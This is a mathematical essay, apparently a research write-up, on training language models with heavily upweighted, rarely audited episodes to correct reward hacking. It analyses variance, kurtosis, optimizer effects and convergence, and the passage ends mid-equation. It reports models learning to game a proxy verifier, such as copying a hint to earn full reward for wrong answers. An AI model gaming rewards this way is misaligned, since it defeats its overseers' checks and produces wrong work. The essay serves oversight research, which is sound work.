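# Heavy-tailed gradients from rarely checked, heavily upweighted training episodes

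## Audited episodes and the weights they carry

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure returns a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can score. These scores are imperfect, and a model can learn to earn high ones without doing the task. A careful check would expose such attempts, but it may cost so much that a developer can check only one attempt in a hundred.

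One remedy is to count each checked attempt a hundred times. Survey statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting* (IPW) and have long used it for groups that their samples under-represent. The weighting makes the average training signal equal to the one that checking every attempt would give, but it also concentrates much of that signal in a few attempts. Because a training run has a finite number of steps, each computed from a small sample, a correct average doesn't determine what any particular run will produce.

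### Training on batches of episodes

An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as a prompt $x$ and the model's full response $y$. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives that response with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The vector $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more probable. Policy-gradient methods multiply $s$ by a number that reflects how good the response was. This number is usually the *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The update makes responses with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

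The algorithm does this for a *batch* of $n$ episodes and takes one step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

Here $\eta$ is the *learning rate* and $u_i$ is the *push* of episode $i$, the direction and size of the change that episode would make to the parameters. (Most software minimises a loss, so the push is the negative of the gradient it computes.) The updated model then produces a new batch. The procedure is *stochastic* because each batch is a random sample, so its average push only estimates the average over all possible episodes.

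Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a small example of how this goes wrong in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table. Their automatic verifier checks only the last two digits of the twelve-digit answer, and every prompt includes a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, a method that scores each response against the other responses to the same prompt, with batches of two prompts and eight responses per prompt. After 20 batches, the share of responses to test prompts that the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

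The verifier's score is a *proxy reward*. A copied hint is a *hack*, an episode that scores well on the proxy but fails a trusted check, called an *audit*. Moya and colleagues also prove that more data from the same verifier would not have helped in general. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" among the accepted responses leaves the entire training record unchanged, so no monitor that uses only this record is guaranteed to tell them apart. The information needed to distinguish them has to come from audits.

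### Why only a few episodes get an audit

In that toy task, a program has the right answer, so audits take no effort, but in the cases that motivate the subject they take expert time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of a cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training episode, so the robot trains on something like "is there any visible dirt on the floor?" The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* emphasizes that in many cases people could eventually judge any single action of an AI system, but the system takes so many actions that the budget for judging each is small. If a run has 100,000 episodes and a proper code review takes two hours, auditing everything takes 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred working years,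 while auditing one episode in a hundred takes roughly one working year.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was an early proponent of training agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of episodes but are evaluated on all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-authored, calls this *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* and draws on an informal essay of his. The labelled episodes, those where the agent sees its reward, may be a random subset, or the agent may request the ones it would learn most from. The obvious baseline is to train only on the labelled episodes, which would probably be very slow, according to the paper. It suggests that learning could be faster if the agent also used the unlabelled episodes, for instance by learning to predict the missing rewards.

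Christiano's *human in the counterfactual loop* consults people much less often. The system asks a person about each decision with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the person would have said. No decision carries a large weight, because predictions replace the missing human judgments, but the quality of oversight then depends on the predictor. IPW needs no predictor, but its estimates are noisier.

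### The weighted gradient and its average

Let $G_i$ be the gradient that episode $i$ would contribute if someone audited it. Let $p_i$ be its *audit probability*, and let $I_i$ equal 1 if the audit happens and 0 if it does not. The IPW gradient for a batch is

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{I_i}{p_i}\, G_i .$$

The factor $1/p_i$ is the episode's *importance weight*. Hold the batch fixed and average over the random choice of what to audit. If every $p_i$ is positive,

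$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{I_i}{p_i}G_i\right] = \frac{p_i}{p_i}\,G_i = G_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat G] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i ,$$

which is the gradient that full auditing would give. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. The proof puts no limit on how small $p_i$ may be, and it uses nothing about the sizes of the $G_i$.

In a current version for language models, Moya and colleagues estimate the gradient of the probability that the model produces a hack, since a step against that gradient makes hacks rarer. An audited hack contributes its vector $s_i$ divided by its audit probability, while audited correct responses and unaudited responses contribute zero. The estimate is the sum of these terms divided by the number of generated responses, including unaudited ones.

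The proof assumes that the policy stays fixed while the batch is drawn from it, that audits return exact labels, and that every response the verifier accepts has a known, positive audit probability. Rejected responses need no audit, because a hack is by definition an accepted response. The condition on audit probabilities is easy to break by accident. If an audit rule never selects responses above a certain length, the estimate omits hacks in those responses, and no choice of weights can correct the omission. A wrong probability causes a milder error. If the true probability is $p$ and the weight is $1/q$, the average is $p/q$ times its correct value.

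When all episodes share one audit probability and the audited gradients are the only training signal, the weight $1/p$ is just a constant in front of the sum, and a smaller learning rate absorbs it. The method has then turned into the baseline of training on labelled episodes alone. The weight starts to matter when audited episodes share a step with something else, and in practice they share it with the proxy. Every episode gets its proxy push $b_i$, and an audited episode also gets a weighted correction towards the true push $t_i$:

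$$u_i = b_i + \frac{I_i}{p_i}\,(t_i - b_i), \qquad \mathbb{E}[u_i] = b_i + (t_i - b_i) = t_i .$$

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applies this formula to rewards. If the proxy gives a hack a reward of 1, the correct reward is 0, and the audit probability is 0.01, a caught hack receives $1 + (0-1)/0.01 = -99$. Ninety-nine uncaught hacks at $+1$ and one caught hack at $-99$ average to the correct reward of 0.

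In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders makes the related suggestion of a penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection, and quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 rule that punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. An agent that understands this arrangement expects to lose by any action it knows to be forbidden, however rarely the check succeeds. Underestimating the detection probability does not weaken the argument, since it only makes the penalty larger. But the argument requires an agent that correctly models the penalty in advance, whereas a policy-gradient step responds only to the penalties that occurred in the batch.

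### Variance and kurtosis

Suppose all audited gradients have the same value $g$ along some parameter. The weighted term $X = (I/p)\,g$ equals $g/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = p\left(\frac{g}{p}\right)^2 = \frac{g^2}{p}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(X) = g^2\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right).$$

The mean of one episode's term stays at $g$ while its second moment grows as $1/p$. At $p = 0.01$, the term's standard deviation is about ten times its mean.

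*Kurtosis*, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, measures how much of the spread comes from rare large values. A normal distribution has kurtosis 3. For the weighted term the fourth central moment is $(g/p)^4\,p(1-p)\,[1 - 3p(1-p)]$, and dividing by the squared variance leaves

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3 ,$$

which is about 98 at $p = 0.01$. The table adds the number of episodes that a developer must average to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the mean.

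| Audit probability | Weight | Variance (in units of $g^2$) | Kurtosis | Episodes for a 10% standard error | Expected audits among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 2.3 | 300 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 900 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 99,900 | 99.9 |

The last column barely changes, since roughly a hundred audits give that precision at any small audit probability. A lower probability spreads those audits over more episodes, and so over more batches. With the 16-response batches of Moya and colleagues and an audit probability of 0.01, at least 85% of batches would contain no audit.

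Kurtosis is higher when gradients differ in size between episodes. In the estimator of Moya and colleagues, an audited correct response contributes zero, so if 5% of responses are hacks and $p = 0.01$, only one response in 2,000 makes a nonzero contribution and the kurtosis rises to about 2,000. They warn that small audit probabilities give noisy estimates, and that the correction from a single batch can fail to reduce hacking even though the correction reduces it on average.

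Their experiment does not test this regime. The lowest audit probability they tried was 0.25, so no weight exceeded 4. They also rescaled each batch's correction to a length set by the size of the optimizer's step, which cancels a uniform factor of $1/p$ completely. Under those conditions, correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% with full auditing and 95.2% with a quarter of accepted responses audited, which took 72 audits per run on average instead of about 293. This is good evidence that a few dozen audits can provide enough information to stop a hack in a simple task, but it is little evidence about training with weights of 100.

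The weight drops out of the kurtosis formula because kurtosis ignores scale. A term that is zero 99 times in 100 has the same kurtosis whether its rare value is 1 or 100. The weight affects kurtosis once there is also ordinary variation between episodes. Suppose 1 episode in 100 is audited, unaudited episodes push by $+1$ and audited ones by $-2$, and each push has independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The kurtosis is then about 3.6, and the audited episodes are hard to distinguish from the noise. Multiplying the audited push by 100 raises the kurtosis to about 97.5.

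### Two senses of "heavy-tailed"

People call gradients like these *heavy-tailed*, a term with a strict and a loose meaning. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) gives a strict definition, in which the probability that the quantity exceeds $t$ falls off like $t^{-\alpha}$ for some positive number $\alpha$, the *tail index*. Moments of order $\alpha$ and above are then infinite. If the tail index is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and a batch average is no longer guaranteed to converge at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

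With a fixed $p$, an IPW gradient is not heavy-tailed in this sense. No weight exceeds $1/p$, so the weighted gradients have finite moments if the unweighted ones do. The average over a batch approaches a normal distribution as the batch grows, but slowly. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) is inversely proportional to the batch size, falling from 95 for one episode to about 6 for a batch of 16 and about 0.1 for a batch of 1,000.

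"Heavy-tailed" fits here in the loose sense that rare large values dominate. Garg and colleagues also move between the senses, because a tail index is hard to estimate from a finite sample. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, they mostly report the fourth root of kurtosis, which is about 1.3 for a normal distribution and would be about 3.1 for the weighted term at $p = 0.01$.

Strictly heavy tails can still arise in two ways that matter for audits. One is an audit rule with no minimum audit probability. Suppose audit probabilities vary across episodes and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that an episode is audited and carries a weight above $t$ is then $\int_0^{1/t} p\,dp = 1/(2t^2)$, so the tail index is exactly 2. The average weight is still 1 and the estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is infinite. Forbidding audit probabilities below 0.01 reduces the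 second moment of the weight to about 4.7.

The other way is a weight that is a ratio of two probabilities, as when a developer reuses episodes from an older version of the model. In an example from Garg and colleagues, samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_2$ are weighted to stand in for samples from one with the same mean but standard deviation $\sigma_1$. If $\sigma_1 \le \sigma_2$, the weights are bounded. If $\sigma_1$ is larger, their tail index is $\sigma_1^2/(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)$. The index is 5.8 when $\sigma_1$ is 10% larger and 1.8 when it is 50% larger, and in the second case the weights have infinite variance.

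### Oversampling instead of weighting

Large weights seem avoidable. For tasks whose stakes vary enormously, say from one cent to 10,000 dollars per decision, Christiano described training on high-stakes decisions more often than they naturally occur and scaling down their rewards by the same factor. Each kind of decision still contributes its correct share of the total, and no single episode produces a very large gradient. For example, a decision worth 1,000 that comes up once in a thousand episodes would be given a value of 1 and make up half the training data.

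This requires a developer to know the stakes before choosing what to train on. The price of a purchase is visible in advance, but a developer learns that an episode was a hack only from the audit, after the model has produced the episode and the auditor has spent time on it. The developer can then train on the audited episode several times, but this does not increase the small number of hacks caught. Christiano described the hardest version of the problem, in which high-stakes decisions are also very rare. The learner then has few examples to learn from, and he did not think anyone really knew how to handle this.

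### A running example

A model with one parameter is enough to show most of what follows. Raising the parameter makes a hack more likely. The proxy pushes the parameter up by 1 in every episode, and full auditing would push it down by 1.01. The audit probability is 0.01. By the correction formula, an audited episode pushes by

$$1 + \frac{-1.01 - 1}{0.01} = 1 - 201 = -200 ,$$

so each unaudited episode pushes up by 1 and each audited one pushes down by 200. The mean push is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 200 = -1.01$, exactly what full auditing would give. The standard deviation is about 20, and 99 episodes in 100 push the wrong way.

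In a batch of 100 episodes the average push depends only on how many audits happen to fall in it:

| Audits in the batch | Probability | Average push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.6% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 37.0% | −1.01 |
| 2 | 18.5% | −3.02 |
| 3 | 6.1% | −5.03 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | −7.04 or lower |

More than a third of batches move the model towards the hack, and about a quarter move it away with at least three times the intended strength. If the optimizer simply adds up these gradients at a fixed learning rate, and the gradients do not change as the parameter moves, the errors cancel in the long run, though a real run may not be long enough for this to happen.

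Most training code rescales gradients as well as adding them. *Gradient clipping* shrinks any gradient longer than a set threshold to that threshold, which in a case like this one can even reverse the direction of the average gradient. *Adam*, the standard optimizer for language models, divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so a rare large gradient also increases the divisor. Moya and colleagues used both, with AdamW (a variant of Adam) and a threshold of 1, and they state that their guarantees hold exactly only for an idealised continuous process that uses neither. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* explains the general problem. Its result about the average raw gradient relies on that gradient being linear in the corrections, but clipping and adaptive optimizers turn gradients into steps nonlinearly. The average step can therefore differ from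 the step that the average gradient would produce.

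## What an unbiased gradient promises when a run contains five audited hacks

Suppose a training run has 20,000 episodes and audits each with probability 0.005, so every audited episode carries a weight of 200. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a constant 5% of episodes are hacks. The run then has about 1,000 hacks and about 100 audits, and about five of those audits catch a hack. If an audit that confirms the proxy reward changes nothing, the run differs from plain proxy training only in those five episodes.

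### How much the count varies

If auditors catch $K$ hacks, the IPW estimate of the hack rate is

$$\hat h = \frac{K}{0.005 \times 20{,}000} = \frac{K}{100},$$

so each caught hack adds one percentage point. $K$ is very nearly a Poisson variable with mean 5, which gives it a standard deviation of $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.2$, or about 45% of the mean. Full auditing of the same 20,000 episodes would bring this down to about 3%.

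| Hacks caught | Estimated hack rate | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 0% to 2% | 12.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 3% or 4% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 17.5% |
| 6 or 7 | 6% or 7% | 25.1% |
| 8 or more | 8% or higher | 13.3% |

If hacks have similar gradients, the total correction is also proportional to $K$. One run in eight therefore gets at most 40% of the intended correction, and slightly more than one in eight gets at least 160%.

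The timing of the caught hacks matters too. On average, the first 2,000 episodes contain ten audits and 0.5 caught hacks, so the chance of catching none is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. In those runs, only the proxy reward has acted on the policy by then. About 8% of runs get halfway without catching a hack. The harm depends on how fast the policy learns to hack, which can be very fast. The digit-replacement model of Moya and colleagues lost nearly all its accuracy within 320 responses. At an audit probability of 0.005, a fifth of runs that short would contain no audits.

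### The average gradient, the average model and the actual run

The proof in the previous section shows that the gradient is right on average at the current parameters. The word "unbiased" can also suggest that the trained model is right on average, or that this particular run will come out right, but the proof doesn't establish either.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* states that claim precisely for GRPO. When the policy and batch are fixed and each advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, the audit scheme affects the expected raw gradient only through each hack's audit probability multiplied by the change in reward when an audit catches it. Auditing a hack half the time and subtracting 2 has the same average effect as auditing it once in 200 times and subtracting 200. Whether auditors pick single responses or whole groups changes the noise but not the average gradient.

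The average trained model is another matter, because each step changes the policy that produces the next batch. Let a single parameter $\theta$ be the log-odds of hacking, starting at $-2.94$ (a 5% hack rate), and treat the first 2,000 episodes as one batch. Say the proxy raises $\theta$ by 0.5 over this batch, while full auditing would lower it by 0.01 for each of the 100 hacks. The net change under full auditing is $-0.5$, which takes the hack rate to 3.1%. With an audit probability of 0.005, each caught hack instead lowers $\theta$ by 2:

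| Hacks caught in the batch | Probability | Hack rate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.7% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | under 0.1% |

The average change in $\theta$ is still $-0.5$, as under full auditing. But the average hack rate is now 5.2%, slightly higher than before training, because the hack rate is a curved function of $\theta$. The next gradient depends on that rate, so from the second batch onwards the average $\theta$ will generally drift from its value under full auditing. The two would stay equal if the expected gradient were linear in $\theta$, because only then does its average across policies equal its value at the average $\theta$.

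A correction of 2 in log-odds is a large step, and smaller steps reduce the discrepancy. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) derives the long-run size of this discrepancy for a fixed learning rate $\eta$ and a strongly convex loss $f$ (roughly, a bowl with a single lowest point $\theta^*$). The parameter keeps moving around an average position, which is $\theta^*$ if the loss is exactly quadratic. Otherwise the average differs from $\theta^*$ by an amount proportional to the learning rate, the variance of the gradient noise and the third derivative of the loss.

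In one dimension the reason is short. Once the process is in balance, the average gradient must be zero, and expanding it around $\theta^*$ gives

$$0 = \mathbb{E}[f'(\theta)] \approx f''\,\mathbb{E}[\theta - \theta^*] + \tfrac12 f'''\,\mathbb{E}[(\theta-\theta^*)^2] .$$

The mean squared deviation is approximately $\eta\sigma^2/(2f'')$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] - \theta^* \approx -\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2 f'''}{4\,(f'')^2} .$$

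The audit part of $\sigma^2$ grows roughly as $1/p$, and so does its contribution to the offset. Halving the audit probability $p$ therefore roughly doubles that contribution, unless the developer also halves the learning rate. Dieuleveut and colleagues show how to cancel the leading error by running the process at learning rates $\eta$ and $2\eta$ and subtracting the second average from twice the first. This works near the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is a strong assumption for a language model that is learning to hack.

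Even if the average parameter across runs were correct, individual runs could still go wrong. The clearest example I know of comes from the literature on baselines.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies a choice between two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. Its update, a natural policy gradient, subtracts a baseline from each reward and divides the result by the probability of the chosen arm, much as IPW divides by an audit probability. Let $q$ be the probability of choosing the better arm, and set the baseline to $-1$. Choosing the better arm then moves the parameter towards that arm by $2/q$, and choosing the worse arm moves it towards the worse arm by $1/(1-q)$. The expected change towards the better arm is $2 - 1 = +1$ at every value of $q$.

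Since this expected push is constant, the parameter averaged across runs always equals its value under noise-free training. Yet over 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs converged to the worse arm at three increasing learning rates. Choosing the worse arm makes a run more likely to choose it again, and Chung and colleagues prove that this can continue forever. The average stays correct because, in rare runs, the better arm is chosen when its probability is tiny and receives an enormous push.

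Lower variance does not reliably prevent this. The same paper gives a three-armed problem where the baseline with the least variance can lead to a worse arm, while a noisier baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), found that natural policy gradient can converge almost surely even with unbounded variance if the updates are not too aggressive.

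The analogy with audits is only partial, because a fixed audit probability does not shrink as the policy changes. A policy that hacks more therefore gets caught more often. At an 8% hack rate, auditors would expect to catch 0.8 hacks in the next 2,000 episodes instead of 0.5. Chung and colleagues likewise show that training converges if every action keeps a large enough probability of being sampled. But random audits preserve only the chance of catching hacks and don't keep correct responses in the data. If the policy almost stops producing correct responses, training has few left to reinforce.

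### What survives in the long run

Unbiasedness does support a guarantee of convergence if training continues indefinitely with suitable learning rates. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter looking for the setting at which a noisy measurement has a given average, and described a sequence of trials that converges in probability to that setting. Stochastic gradient descent applies the idea to a noisy gradient whose average should be zero. The usual conditions on the learning rate $\eta_k$ at step $k$ are

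$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \eta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \eta_k^2 < \infty .$$

Because the learning rates $\eta_k$ have an infinite sum, the parameter can move as far as necessary. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\eta_k^2\sigma^2$ to the accumulated variance at each step, so the total stays finite when the squared learning rates have a finite sum. Learning rates proportional to $1/k$ satisfy both conditions. A smaller audit probability $p$ multiplies the accumulated variance by a constant, which leaves it finite, so convergence holds for any fixed positive $p$.

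The constant does determine how long convergence takes. For a strongly convex loss and learning rates of this kind, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives an upper bound on the expected excess loss. Once the starting point has stopped mattering, the bound is proportional to $M/k$, where $M$ bounds the variance of the gradient. With one episode per step and audit noise dominating, $M$ is roughly $g^2/p$ for a typical audited gradient of size $g$, so

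$$\text{excess loss} \;\lesssim\; C\,\frac{g^2}{p\,k} .$$

The denominator $pk$ is the expected number of audits. Larger batches don't change this, because they divide the variance and the number of steps by the same factor. A developer who generates ten times as many episodes on the same audit budget has to cut $p$ by a factor of ten, which leaves the bound unchanged.

Three features of real training weaken even this guarantee. With a fixed learning rate, the bound in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* falls only to a floor proportional to the learning rate times $M$. Language models also have non-convex training objectives, for which the corresponding theorem shows only that the expected squared gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero at some points in training, and a policy that always hacks could also have a gradient near zero. Finally, real training is finite, and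 the guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes. In the review's example of a quadratic problem with a single variable and a slightly wrong learning-rate schedule, the distance to the solution still exceeds 0.01 after a billion steps.

### Effective sample size

*Effective sample size* expresses the precision of weighted data as a number of equally weighted samples. Take the weighted average $\sum_i w_i x_i / \sum_i w_i$ of independent values that each have variance $\sigma^2$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $n$ values has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and setting the two equal gives

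$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

If $m$ audited episodes all carry weight $1/p$, the effective sample size is $(m/p)^2 / (m/p^2) = m$. For the 20,000-episode run, that is about 100, the number of audits. Unequal weights lower the effective sample size. If one of 100 audited episodes has ten times the weight of the others, it drops to $109^2/199$, or about 60.

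Even 100 is too high a figure when the aim is to learn about hacks. The formula assumes that every audit is equally informative, but 95 of the 100 find no hack and so give no gradient direction that would discourage one.

The weighted average above divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps a run with unusually many audits from exaggerating its estimate, but *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) points out that such a ratio is not exactly unbiased in finite samples. The change would also help little here, lowering the relative error of the hack rate only from about 45% to 44%.

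A more drastic option is to shrink the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes full weights as unbiased but numerically unstable in small samples, and lists methods that accept some bias in return for stability. One method raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a weight of 200 becomes about 14, and the average correction falls to 7% of what full auditing would apply. In the log-odds example, where full auditing outweighs the proxy by only two to one, the proxy would then outweigh the correction.

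### A bound for a finite number of episodes

Active learning has a guarantee that does not wait for infinity. In active learning, a program sees a stream of unlabelled examples and pays for the labels it wants. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, have it request the label of example $t$ with probability $p_t$ and weight each label it gets by $1/p_t$. For a candidate predictor $h$ with losses between 0 and 1, let $L(h)$ be the true average loss and $L_T(h)$ the weighted estimate after $T$ examples. If no $p_t$ is below a minimum $p_{\min} > 0$, then with probability greater than $1-\delta$, every $h$ in a finite set $H$ satisfies

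$$|L_T(h) - L(h)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt 2}{p_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln (2/\delta)}{T}} .$$

The simplest version of the audit problem is to estimate the hack rate of one unchanging policy ($|H| = 1$) with 95% confidence. With $T = 20{,}000$ and $p_{\min} = 0.005$, the right-hand side of the bound is 3.8, which is uninformative because a hack rate always lies between 0 and 1. The bound first drops below 1 at about 295,000 episodes, or nearly 1,500 audits.

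Part of this pessimism comes from the proof. A weighted loss can be as large as $1/p_{\min}$, and the proof uses Azuma's inequality, which bounds a sum using the maximum size of its terms but not how rarely they reach it. The required number of episodes therefore grows as $1/p_{\min}^2$, while the variance grows only as $1/p$. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, gives a margin of about 7.4 percentage points for the same run. That margin is informative, but still too wide to distinguish a hack rate of 5% from zero.

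The minimum probability limits how large the weighted terms can get. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) still assumes a positive minimum in its analysis of the same scheme. Beygelzimer and colleagues removed the need for this assumption by keeping a set of plausible predictors and setting $p_t$ to the largest difference between their possible losses on example $t$. This makes $p_t$ small only if the label makes little difference, and the weighted difference in loss between two plausible predictors never exceeds 1. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) shows that, with well-chosen probabilities, an algorithm that sees only some of the labels can have roughly the same error bound as a learner that sees every label.

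The rule is hard to apply to audits because the proxy scores hacks highly. Any accepted response might be a hack until evidence rules that out, so the rule would at first require auditing every accepted response. Audits could narrow the possibilities over time, but these theorems also assume that the stream of examples does not depend on what the program has learned. A policy in training changes its own stream, and may produce new kinds of hack after auditors have learned to recognise the old ones.

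### Weighting only the difference

The main reply to all this is that most of the noise is avoidable. Every episode has a proxy reward $a$, which is usually right, so there is no need to multiply the whole audited reward $c$ by $1/p$. The correction formula from the previous section applies the weight only to the difference between the two. For rewards, this *difference form* is $a + (I/p)(c - a)$. It has the same average as the plain form $(I/p)\,c$, but a different variance:

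$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{plain}} = \left(\frac1p - 1\right)c^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{difference}} = \left(\frac1p - 1\right)(c-a)^2 .$$

The difference form has less audit noise whenever $(c-a)^2$ is smaller than $c^2$ on average. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the proxy errs only by accepting hacks, then $c^2$ averages to the share of correct responses and $(c-a)^2$ to the share of hacks. Suppose 45% of episodes in the example run are correct, 5% are hacks and the proxy rejects the rest. The plain form has an average audit variance of about 90 per episode and the difference form about 10. If the plain form first subtracts the mean reward, as most training code does, the difference form's advantage falls from a factor of nine to about five.

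The advantage disappears once hacks outnumber correct responses. In Moya and colleagues' task, 39% of responses were hacks at the start and 30.5% were correct, so the difference form would already have been slightly noisier than the plain form without a baseline. By the end of uncorrected training, it would have had about 44 times the variance. The method works best while the proxy is still mostly right, which is a reason to start auditing early.

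*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested estimators of this form in simulations with pools of 4,000 records and about 100 audits each. In its hardest case, the true value was $-0.104$, while the proxy gave $+0.0105$. Uniform random audits cut the typical error to 0.058, about half the error of the proxy alone but still more than half the size of the true value. Concentrating audits where the proxy had erred in the past did worse, with an error of 0.066, and its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88.9% of the time.

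A better proxy would reduce the difference further, but to reduce it much, the proxy would have to distinguish hacks from correct responses. In the example run, one accepted response in ten is a hack, and lowering the proxy's reward for accepted responses from 1 to their true average of 0.9 reduces the average of $(c-a)^2$ only from 0.05 to 0.045.

The difference form cannot remove the noise from the hacks themselves. It makes the correction zero wherever the proxy is right, so only caught hacks produce corrections, but the number caught still has a relative standard deviation of 45%, and each correction is still very large. With rewards of 0 and 1, a caught hack in the example run receives $-199$. In one experiment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a hack that passes the weak check earns 1.2, and its intended reward is $-0.8$. At the audit probability of 0.28 used there, a caught hack receives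 $-5.94$, and even corrections of that size reduced accuracy. At 0.005, the same formula would give $-398.8$.

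## A one-parameter model: how rare weights limit the learning rate

A correction of several hundred does little damage if the learning rate is small enough. The limit on the learning rate depends on the audit probability, and we can calculate it exactly for a model with one parameter.

### The ceiling

Let $\theta$ be the parameter's distance from the value where full auditing would leave it, and let the loss be $h\theta^2/2$. The number $h$ is the *curvature*, which sets how fast the gradient $h\theta$ grows with distance. Each step uses one episode. With probability $p$ an audit happens and the gradient arrives with weight $1/p$. Otherwise the gradient is zero. After one step at learning rate $\eta$,

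$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} (1 - \eta h/p)\,\theta & \text{with probability } p,\\ \theta & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

Squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{\text{new}}^2] = \left[(1-p) + p\left(1 - \frac{\eta h}{p}\right)^2\right]\theta^2 = \left(1 - 2\eta h + \frac{\eta^2h^2}{p}\right)\theta^2 .$$

The mean squared distance shrinks only if the factor in front of $\theta^2$ is below 1, which requires $\eta < 2p/h$. For $h = 1$, the learning rate must be below 2 when every episode is audited and below 0.02 when the audit probability is 0.01. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, derive a stability condition for a loss with two minima that reduces to this one when the weighted group makes up the whole population.

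The mean squared distance shrinks fastest at $\eta = p/h$, where each step multiplies it by $1-p$. At that rate an audited step multiplies the distance by $1 - 1 = 0$, so the first audit removes the whole error, and the distance does not change before then. With $p = 0.01$, half of all runs have not had an audit after 69 steps.

The limit on the learning rate is much looser for the average distance, which shrinks by a factor $1 - \eta h$ per step whatever the audit probability and so converges for any $\eta$ below $2/h$. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, prove more generally that, near a minimum, the average path of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the path full-batch gradient descent would take, and that the limit for the mean square is never higher. With $p = 0.01$ and $h = 1$, a learning rate of $\eta = 0.05$ lies between the two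 limits, and each audit multiplies the distance by $1 - 5 = -4$. After 100 steps, the average of $\theta$ over runs is 0.6% of its starting value, but no run is closer to the minimum than where it began. Runs with an odd number of audits are on the opposite side of the minimum from runs with an even number, so they nearly cancel in the average.

In this first model, the ceiling is the ordinary limit $2/h$ applied to the weighted curvature $h/p$. A developer can stay below it by dividing the learning rate by 100, but this slows learning from everything else that uses the same rate. When a gradient with curvature 1 arrives at every step, training could remove the error in one step at $\eta = 1$, but needs 34 steps to halve it at $\eta = 0.02$.

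Unequal curvatures lower the ceiling further. If episode $i$ has curvature $h_i$ and audit probability $p_i$, the same calculation gives

$$\eta < \frac{2\,\overline{h}}{\overline{h^2/p}},$$

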